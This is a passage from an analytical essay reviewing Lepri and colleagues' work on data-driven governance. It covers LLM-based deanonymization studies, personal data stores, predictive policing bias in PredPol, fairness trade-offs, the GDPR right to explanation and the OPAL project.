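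Text can reveal a person's identity too. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) took 338 users of the forum Hacker News who had linked to their LinkedIn profiles, removed the links and other direct identifiers, and asked an AI agent to identify them. It identified 226 correctly and 25 wrongly. The researchers note that people who publish their own names are easier to identify than those trying to stay anonymous.

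Wen and Li (2026), in *AgentDoxx*, wrote 822 fictional interviews based on real people with public web pages, and the best models named the person in 47–48% of them. Masking the names of people, places and organisations gave little protection, as at least one model still named the person in 85% of a sample of interviews that models had already identified. But when Wen and Li tried to match 1,250 real interviews released by the AI company Anthropic, they could verify only 43 matches, or 3.4%. They may have missed some, since nobody outside the company knows who the interviewees were. Most people are still hard to name, but an attacker can try everyone for a few dollars each, without knowing in advance who will be easy to identify.

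### Personal data stores and the insurer

If removing names is no longer enough to protect privacy, an obvious response is to stop handing over the records and use a personal data store, a secure repository where people control a copy of their phone, location or health data. A company that wants to learn something from the data sends a request, which the person can accept or refuse. In stricter designs, the company's program runs where the data are stored, and the company receives only the answer.

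Lepri and colleagues illustrate this with Enigma, a platform from MIT. In their example, analysts at an insurance company want to test a model on people's mobile phone data. The phone users keep their data in Enigma and give the analysts permission to run the study. The analysts get their results "but nothing else", and the users and the owners of the computers that ran the study are paid.

The original design relied on a branch of cryptography called secure multi-party computation. In a simple example, a woman who made 12 trips splits that number at random into 5 and 7, and gives one part to each of two computers. A man who made 20 trips splits his into 23 and −3. The first computer adds 5 and 23 to get 28, and the second adds 7 and −3 to get 4. Adding these results gives the correct total of 32 trips, but neither computer alone can work out how many trips either person made.

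Enigma did not become a market for personal data. The company raised about $45 million in 2017 by selling digital tokens. In 2020 the US Securities and Exchange Commission found that it should have registered the sale, and the company agreed to pay a $500,000 penalty and offer investors their money back. The technology continued as Secret Network, a blockchain used mostly for cryptocurrency applications. The network relied on secure areas inside Intel chips to keep data private. In 2022 security researchers showed that they could extract the master key from such a chip and decrypt the network's private transactions.

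A better-built store would still help protect against re-identification, because an attacker can't search for Scott in a dataset that nobody has released. But the phone operator and the bank need the records to send bills and settle payments, so they would keep the originals and the store would hold duplicates. The store's answers could also reveal information about one person. If the insurer asks for the total number of trips made by 100 people, and then for the total made by the same people without Scott, it can subtract the second from the first to find how many trips Scott made.

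### Data about other people

Data ownership protects people much less against inference. Suppose the insurer's study, in which everyone consented and was paid, finds that people whose phones move around at 3 a.m. have more accidents. The insurer can now raise the premium of any customer whose phone moves at night, including one who refused to take part, if it can find out that one fact. A company that wants to predict what most people would rather keep private needs only a small minority to disclose it. Kosinski and colleagues built their model from 58,000 volunteers at a time when Facebook had more than a billion users.

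It is also often unclear who owns a record. When Anna calls Ben, the phone operator's log describes both of them. If Anna may sell that record alone, she can sell information about Ben without his consent. If both must agree, Ben can stop Anna from using her own call history.

The legal scholar Salomé Viljoen turned this into a general argument in *A Relational Theory of Data Governance* (2021). Privacy law and proposals for data ownership both deal with the relation between a person and the company that collects their data, which she calls vertical. But much of the value of data lies in horizontal relations between people who resemble each other, because a company can apply what it learns from some of them to the rest. In her example, a company trains software on photos of tattoos and sells it to police to identify gang members. One man shares a photo of his tattoo, and police detain another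 man who has a similar one. Asking the first man's permission, or paying him, does not help the second. Viljoen concludes that democratic institutions should decide which uses of data are legitimate, taking into account everyone affected.

If enough people refused to share their data, the models would get worse. But individual ownership gives people no way to act together, and no single refusal makes a noticeable difference, so each person has a reason to take the money.

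Lepri and Oliver moved some way towards this view. With Alex Pentland, an MIT computer scientist who had also worked on Enigma and on the card study, they published a revised account of their requirements, Lepri, Oliver and Pentland (2021), in *Ethical Machines*. It keeps data ownership but adds several further protections:

- In a data cooperative, members pool their data under an organisation that they own and that has a legal duty to act in their interest, much like a credit union.
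- Differential privacy typically adds random noise to results, so that they look almost the same whether or not any one person's data were included.
- Federated learning trains a shared model on data that stay with each organisation or device, which send back only updates to the model.

Differential privacy stops anyone from learning about one person by subtracting one aggregate result from another, because added noise hides the difference that person makes. Lepri and colleagues say that federated learning alone is weaker, because a model can memorise details of its training data, which an attacker may then extract. They suggest combining it with differential privacy.

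But neither technique stops the insurer from charging night-time travellers more. Differential privacy limits how much including a person's record can affect them, but it deliberately preserves the general patterns that the study is meant to find. A cooperative comes closer to answering Viljoen, because it can refuse on behalf of all its members or bargain over how a buyer will use the results. However, it has no duty to outsiders, and its members might profit from selling predictions about them. Protecting everyone would require a rule on what insurers may use to set prices.

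The EU has tried to make such intermediaries trustworthy. Since September 2023, its Data Governance Act has required companies that broker data sharing, including data cooperatives, to notify a national authority, and has forbidden them to use the data for their own ends. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed moving these rules into a broader law, the Data Act, and making registration voluntary, which would loosen control over intermediaries in the hope of getting more of them. EU law gives people rights over their data, such as the right to get a copy or have it deleted, but neither version of the rules gives them ownership in the chapter's sense.

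### Families in Trento

The chapter's third requirement is the living lab, and its main example is the Mobile Territorial Lab in Trento, which Fondazione Bruno Kessler set up with Telecom Italia, Telefónica and the MIT Media Lab. For more than three years, the lab used smartphones and questionnaires to record the calls, messages, movements and spending of over 100 families. The participants had a personal data store called MyDataStore. With their permission, it could anonymise their data and share them with other families with young children, so that parents could compare how much they spent or how often they got out of the house.

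In *Money Walks* (2014), Staiano, Oliver, Lepri and others used the lab to find out what people thought their data were worth. For six weeks, 60 participants put prices on four kinds of data from their phones: communications, locations, use of apps, and photos. The data came as single items, as totals or as interpretations of what the person had been doing. To get honest answers, the researchers ran reverse second-price auctions, in which the person who asks for the least wins and receives the second-lowest price asked. Suppose Anna would sell her location for €2 and the next-lowest price is €3. If she asks for €2, she gets €3. If she asks for €4, she loses the sale. Asking for less than €2 would never raise her payment, and she might have to sell for less than the data are worth to her.

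Participants put the highest value on location, which fits the evidence on how revealing it is. Lepri and colleagues say the results support giving people back control of their data. The results do show that people care about some data more than others, and that a single consent button for everything is a poor design. But the prices people ask for their data are weak evidence that they have a right to control it. The auction also buys from whoever asks for the least, so buyers in a real market that worked this way would get most of their data from people who need the money or don't mind being watched, and then apply what they learned to everybody else.

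The Trento lab tested ways of sharing data, but the chapter's account of it describes no clear public policy. The other example, the Laboratorio Urbano in Bogotá, fits even less well. Data-Pop Alliance and the MIT Media Lab launched it in May 2016 with the city government and the Chamber of Commerce, to work on mobility and safety through joint research and "dialogues". The chapter mentions no volunteers trying out a policy there. Letouzé and Lepri later studied crime in Bogotá as part of the four-city comparison described above, but they analysed existing data rather than testing a policy with residents.

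### What volunteers can show

A three-year study with volunteers can show whether the software works, whether people understand what they are agreeing to, and how they use the controls once the novelty has worn off. If volunteers who like technology can't understand a permission screen, other people probably won't either.

Living labs are much less informative about people who chose not to take part, who may be the ones a new policy would hurt most. A policy can also have different effects once everyone takes part. An insurance discount for sharing location data looks harmless among 60 volunteers, but if nearly all drivers take it, the insurer will assume that the rest have something to hide and charge them more.

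Researchers can reduce the bias that comes from studying volunteers by inviting people at random, paying them properly and recording who refuses. A city could also choose districts by lottery to receive a policy first and compare them with the others. This would measure the policy's effect on people who would never have volunteered, but it would also impose the policy on them without their consent, which the living lab was meant to avoid. Imposing it may be unavoidable for policing or taxation.

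Living labs are missing from the 2021 list of requirements. Lepri and colleagues name three: privacy-preserving machine learning together with data ownership; transparency and accountability; and fairness, which the chapter had treated as a risk but not as a separate requirement. In place of living labs, they make only a general call to develop algorithms with citizens and evaluate them "in the real-world". Yet the conclusion about escaping tyranny is almost word for word the same as in the chapter. They don't explain why they dropped a requirement they had called necessary four years earlier.

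## Opacity, discrimination and accountability

Lepri and colleagues kept transparency and accountability on their list of requirements but dropped living labs. Transparency means openness about the data and how the model works. Accountability means somebody answers for a decision and has to put it right. In the chapter, they mostly treat the two as a pair, but an institution can have one without the other.

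### Three kinds of opacity

The sociologist Jenna Burrell, in *How the machine 'thinks'* (2016), distinguished three reasons why people can't see how an algorithm reaches its results. Lepri and colleagues attach a remedy to each:

- Intentional opacity is secrecy, usually to protect a company's intellectual property. Legislators could push decision makers towards open-source software, though companies and governments have an interest in resisting this.
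- Illiterate opacity comes from a lack of technical skill, since most people could not follow the code even if they had it. Schools could teach more computational thinking, and independent experts could advise the people affected.
- Intrinsic opacity comes from the model itself. A deep neural network may combine millions of numbers in ways that its own developers can't put into words. Institutions could use models that people can interpret, even if these "might yield lower accuracy".

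The independent adviser is probably the most practical of these remedies, because a better school curriculum would come too late for somebody who has just failed a credit check.

In *Stop explaining black box machine learning models for high stakes decisions* (2019), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued that simple models are usually as accurate as complex ones when the data are a table of meaningful variables, such as age and income. Her best-known example concerns COMPAS, a commercial score that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. COMPAS can draw on more than 130 factors, but a model with three rules was about as accurate on data from one Florida county. It predicted a new arrest within two years for anyone with more than three prior offences, for men aged 18 to 20, and for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three priors. A defendant can check those rules by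 hand and object if the file lists somebody else's offence.

Rudin does not extend this claim to images or sound. Phone records fall in between, because analysts must first turn raw logs into hundreds of statistics. But in the study of American families described above, a model with four variables nearly matched the best of 160 teams. For decisions about individuals, it seems fair to make the seller of a complex model prove that it is enough better than a simple one to matter.

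Lepri and colleagues also mention LIME, a method for explaining a complex model's predictions after they are made, without replacing the model. LIME takes one case, changes the inputs slightly many times, records how the model's prediction changes, and fits a simple model to the results. It might show, for example, that a short credit history was the main reason a loan application was rejected. Rudin objects that such an explanation is only an approximation, since one that always agreed with the complex model would make that model unnecessary. Where the two disagree, the explanation misinforms the applicant.

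### The right to an explanation

Lepri and colleagues cite the "right to an explanation" in the GDPR, the EU data protection law that took effect in 2018, as an example of a law against secrecy. When they wrote, it was doubtful that the GDPR contained such a right. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi argued in 2017 that it did not, because the law mentions an explanation only in a recital, an introductory passage without binding force. The binding article on automated decisions lets people ask for a human to intervene, give their point of view and contest the result. Selbst and Powles replied the same year that other articles entitle people to "meaningful information about the logic involved", and that this should mean enough to use those rights.

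The EU's highest court largely settled the dispute in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. Dun & Bradstreet cited trade secrecy and told her little more than that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". Its information even suggested that her credit was very good.

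The Court of Justice of the EU held that the GDPR gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of the mechanism and its result. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step does not satisfy this right, because neither is concise and intelligible. The court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds that it may be appropriate to tell people how far different data would have changed the outcome. A company that claims trade secrecy must show the information to a regulator or court, which then decides how much the person may see.

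Lepri and colleagues were therefore correct that the right exists but wrong about what kind of remedy it is. It does not push anyone towards open source, and publishing the code would not have met the company's duty to CK. Enforcing the right can also be slow. An Austrian court found in CK's favour in October 2019, and more than five years later she was still trying to get that decision enforced.

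The right covers only decisions that a machine makes alone and that seriously affect someone. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the court closed one loophole by ruling that a credit score is itself such a decision if a lender relies heavily on it. Most police work, however, falls under a separate EU directive. The AI Act has its own right to an explanation, which also covers decisions that people make with the help of a high-risk system, such as one used for credit checks. But the EU has moved the deadline for high-risk systems from August 2026 to December 2027, according to FinTech Global's *Brussels delays high-risk AI rules, not the rulebook itself*, and it is unclear how much protection this right offers before then.

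The GDPR may change too. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed letting companies refuse access requests that they can show are abusive. According to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, the member states agreed their own position on the wider package in October 2026. They still had to negotiate with the European Parliament, and the court's reading stands until those negotiations finish.

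### Four routes to discrimination

An explanation helps one person contest one decision. It is much less use against discrimination, which may show up only when somebody compares thousands of decisions. Lepri and colleagues describe four ways in which algorithms can discriminate:

- The model gives too much weight to a variable such as postcode. Police software may then associate poor African-American neighbourhoods with crime and treat everyone who lives there accordingly.
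- An institution decides to sort people into categories at all, which the authors consider a possible form of direct discrimination.
- Somebody uses a model in a setting it does not fit.
- Biased data serve both as the reason for using an algorithm and as the proof that it works.

The point about categories is too broad. Direct discrimination normally means treating people worse because of a trait such as race or sex, and a bank that sorts borrowers by income is not doing that. The point about postcodes could go further. A model that gives postcodes the weight that makes its predictions most accurate can still penalise a careful borrower for her neighbours' defaults. Lepri and colleagues give a similar example, in which some credit card companies cut customers' limits because other people who used the same shops had repaid badly.

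A thought experiment by Cynthia Dwork and others shows how a model can fail in the wrong setting. In one culture the most talented students study engineering, and in another they study finance. A recruiter from the second culture who prefers finance graduates will pick the weaker candidates from the first culture, and a rule against looking at applicants' backgrounds would stop the recruiter from noticing the mistake.

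### Two districts with equal crime

A simple example shows the circular use of data. Suppose two districts, North and South, each have 100 crimes a month, and each police patrol records five of them. Out of habit, the police send six patrols to North and four to South. They record 30 crimes in North and 20 in South, so a program trained on these records rates North as the riskier district. Each month the police chief moves one more patrol there.

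| Month | Patrols (North / South) | Recorded crimes (North / South) | North's share of recorded crime |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 / 4 | 30 / 20 | 60% |
| 2 | 7 / 3 | 35 / 15 | 70% |
| 3 | 8 / 2 | 40 / 10 | 80% |
| 4 | 9 / 1 | 45 / 5 | 90% |
| 5 | 10 / 0 | 50 / 0 | 100% |

Crime hasn't changed in either district, but the program seems to improve every month because a growing share of the recorded crime happens where it predicted. By the fifth month, South looks perfectly safe.

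Reports from residents weaken this loop. Suppose residents of each district report another 40 crimes a month, and the chief divides the patrols in proportion to all recorded crime. The districts then record 70 and 60 crimes in the first month, the chief splits the next month's patrols about 5.4 to 4.6, and within a few months the two districts get nearly equal patrols. So the loop should be strongest for offences that police mostly discover themselves, such as drug possession, and weaker for those that residents usually report, such as burglary.

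PredPol's chief executive made much the same defence to The Markup, saying that the software used crimes reported by victims and that the company advised clients against forecasting drug offences, but four of them did so. Victims' reports are also biased. According to US government figures cited by The Markup, people who earn $50,000 or more report crimes to the police 12% less often than people who earn $25,000 or less. A poor district can therefore look more dangerous than a rich one with the same amount of crime, even before police are sent there.

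### Whom PredPol's forecasts targeted

In 2021 reporters from The Markup and Gizmodo analysed 5.9 million PredPol forecasts for 38 police agencies, which they found on an unsecured server. The fewer white residents an area had, the more likely the software was to predict a crime there, and poorer areas also got more predictions than richer ones. In Elgin, Illinois, the software made 2,900 predictions in 29 months for a low-income housing complex, and 154 for a mostly white area four miles north. Some white neighbourhoods elsewhere went years without a prediction.

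PredPol did not use data on race. The reporters compared its forecasts with who lived in each area, not with actual crime levels, which nobody knows. The pattern could come from more crime, more reporting by victims, more policing or a mix of these. In 11 cities, the areas with many forecasts also had high overall arrest rates, which suggests that the software mostly sent officers where they already went.

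Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler (2018) had better evidence on the forecasts' effects. In the randomised trial in Los Angeles described above, they found no significant difference in the racial make-up of arrests between days with the algorithm's map and days with a human analyst's. Two of them were founders of PredPol, but random assignment makes the finding hard to dismiss. It shows that the software was no worse than the analysts in this respect, though both may have been unfair.

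The founders knew about the disparity. In another 2018 paper, they calculated that the algorithm would have targeted Black and Latino neighbourhoods in Indianapolis up to 400% more than white ones. They designed a version that spread its predictions more evenly, but it matched later crime reports less well. The company did not adopt it, and its chief executive told The Markup that the change would have reduced protection for the neighbourhoods with the most victims.

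### Fairness criteria that conflict

The company and its critics disagreed about what fairness requires, and mathematicians have shown that such disagreements can be unavoidable. The chapter leaves out this result, but Lepri, Oliver and colleagues (2018) discuss it in *Fair, transparent and accountable algorithmic decision-making processes*, which went online in 2017, within a year of the chapter.

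Lepri and colleagues first explain why deleting race from the data isn't enough, since a postcode may carry much the same information. They then discuss a proof by Jon Kleinberg and others about scores that predict, for instance, who will reoffend. The proof concerns two kinds of demand that both sound reasonable. The first is that a given score should mean the same risk in every group. The second is that the average score among people who will not reoffend should be the same in every group, and likewise among people who will.

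An invented example shows the conflict:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People | 100 | 100 |
| People who reoffend | 50 | 20 |
| People rated high risk | 80 | 20 |
| High-risk people who reoffend | 48 (60%) | 12 (60%) |
| People who don't reoffend but are rated high risk | 32 of 50 (64%) | 8 of 80 (10%) |

In both groups, 60% of the people rated high risk and 10% of those rated low risk reoffend, so each rating means the same thing in both groups. Yet among people who do not reoffend, members of group A are more than six times as likely as members of group B to be rated high risk. Kleinberg and others proved that no score can both mean the same thing in each group and give people who do not reoffend the same chance of a high rating, unless the groups reoffend at the same rate or the predictions are perfect.

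This was the central issue in the dispute over COMPAS. Journalists at ProPublica reported in 2016 that COMPAS wrongly rated Black defendants as high risk far more often than white ones, and its vendor replied that a given score meant the same risk for both. Lepri and colleagues conclude that people have to decide which kind of fairness matters most for each problem. Another difficulty is that courts and police record arrests rather than offences. If group A lives in North, some of its 50 reoffenders may be in the table only because police patrolled there.

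### People who never learn that they were marked

Lepri and colleagues worry about what they call algorithmic stigma, in which a black-box model marks people as bad risks and those people may never find out. A person can demand fair treatment only after discovering that an algorithm was involved.

They come to this idea from ordinary background checks. Companies that check job applicants and tenants have harmed hundreds of thousands of people through simple mistakes, such as confusing one person with another. The chapter says that these mistakes are "bound to disappear" under data-driven methods, but that opaque models would cause similar harm in ways that are harder to trace. In the later paper, Lepri and colleagues say only that the mistakes "may be bound to decrease". Even that looks optimistic, because Laperruque (2026), in *'Synthetic Suspicion' and the Perils of AI-Prompted Police Actions*,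 reports at least three cases in the past year in which someone spent months in jail after facial recognition software matched them to the wrong person.

The US Border Patrol provides the clearest example of the stigma. *Border Patrol monitoring drivers and detaining those with 'suspicious' travel patterns* (Tau and Burke, 2025) describes a network of cameras, some hidden in traffic barrels, that records licence plates across the country. An algorithm flags vehicles based on their origin, destination and route. Agents then tip off local police, who stop the driver for something else, such as speeding or a dangling air freshener. Officers call these "whisper" or "wall" stops because they hide the real reason.

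In 2022 sheriff's deputies in Texas stopped Alek Schott, who had driven from Houston to a business meeting and stayed overnight about 80 miles from the Mexican border. They held him for more than an hour, searched his car and found nothing. One deputy said that "nine times out of 10, this is what happens". In 2025 police stopped Lorenzo Gutierrez Lugo, a driver for a parcel company, and arrested him over cash that his employer said came from customers. Prosecutors brought no charges, but the employer estimates he spent $20,000 on lawyers.

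People's finances can also attract police attention. Cox (2026) revealed in *A Secretive DHS ‘Predictive Policing’ Unit is Analyzing Americans’ Financial Habits* that the Border Patrol has Predictive Intelligence Targeting Teams, which pass tips to local police. In May, officers in Montana pulled over Kyle Olson and told him that his licence plate was partly obstructed. They charged him with driving under the influence, and prosecutors later added a charge over the marijuana in his car. Olson learned the real reason for the stop from a document he received in the court case, in which an agent wrote that he had seen "financial activity patterns commonly associated with illicit narcotics activity" (quoted in Techdirt's *DHS Feeding Citizens’ Bank Records To Predictive Policing Units To Find Drivers*, 2026). The agent described reviewing databases, so an algorithm may not have picked Olson out.

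Olson did have drugs in his car, and a former agent told Tau and Burke that he found contraband in 85% of the stops he prompted once he had learned which patterns to look for. Another former official knew of no successful seizure based on plate patterns alone. Outsiders can't tell which experience is typical. The drivers whose stories are public mostly learned the truth because they faced charges, sued or asked questions. Someone who drove off with a warning for speeding faces no charges and has no reason to sue or ask questions.

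In these cases the stigmatiser is an agency whose staff chose to hide what they were doing, not the "unaccountable machine" that Lepri and colleagues imagined. According to Tau and Burke, the Border Patrol has proposed dropping charges to avoid revealing details of its plate readers. None of the remedies for Burrell's three kinds of opacity would have helped Schott. He could have studied the source code of a perfectly interpretable model without learning that it had flagged him. He needed the police to tell him why they had stopped him, and a court that could punish them for lying about it.

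### Accountability and the OPAL project

By their 2018 paper, Lepri and colleagues had concluded that transparency and auditing "do not necessarily suffice for accountability". They give several reasons for keeping parts of a system secret. People may game a rule once they know it, a lender has legitimate business secrets, and the data may reveal private facts about others. People also learn less than they might expect from seeing inside a system that makes random choices or keeps updating itself.

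"The Tyranny of Data?" discusses methods from Joshua Kroll and others for proving things about a secret rule without publishing it. An agency can deposit a cryptographic fingerprint of its rule in advance, so that a court can later check that nobody changed the rule. Another technique lets the agency prove that its rule has some property, such as ignoring race, without revealing anything else. These methods can show that an agency applied the same rule to everyone, but not that the rule was a good one, and somebody still has to make the agency use them.

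The authors' own proposal is Open Algorithms, or OPAL, which they helped to create with the phone company Orange and other partners. It lets outsiders learn from a company's data without receiving the data. As Lepri and colleagues describe it, a query works like this:

1. Somebody writes an algorithm, for example one that estimates population density from phone records.
2. Experts, public institutions or representatives of the affected communities vet it for bias and side effects, and sign the approved version digitally.
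3. A user, such as a statistics office, asks the company to run it, and the company may refuse.
4. The algorithm runs on the company's own servers, behind its firewall.
5. The company can filter the result and check whether the same user could combine several answers to expose one person.
6. The user receives the aggregate result, and a shared log can store fingerprints of the query and the answer for later audits.

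This is a sensible design for poverty maps and disease models, where the user needs totals. The vetting also happens before anyone acts on the results, whereas CK and Schott could only complain afterwards. But the log records each question and not how the answer is used, so a ministry could run an approved algorithm and use the resulting map to decide which settlement to clear.

When the paper appeared, OPAL pilots were under way in Senegal and Colombia with the support of the national statistics offices and major phone operators, and the partners hoped to add two more countries by the end of 2018. Lepri and colleagues describe plans for training, workshops and a local advisory board, but they report no results that changed a policy. Their account therefore supports OPAL's design but does not yet show that it succeeds in practice.

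Lepri and colleagues acknowledge that vetting an algorithm does not guarantee good results if the data are poor, and that OPAL does not by itself correct bias in the data. It also "does not address internal uses of data" by the companies that take part. For example, a phone operator could run vetted algorithms for the statistics office and, on the same servers, score its customers for loans with a model that nobody outside the company has seen.
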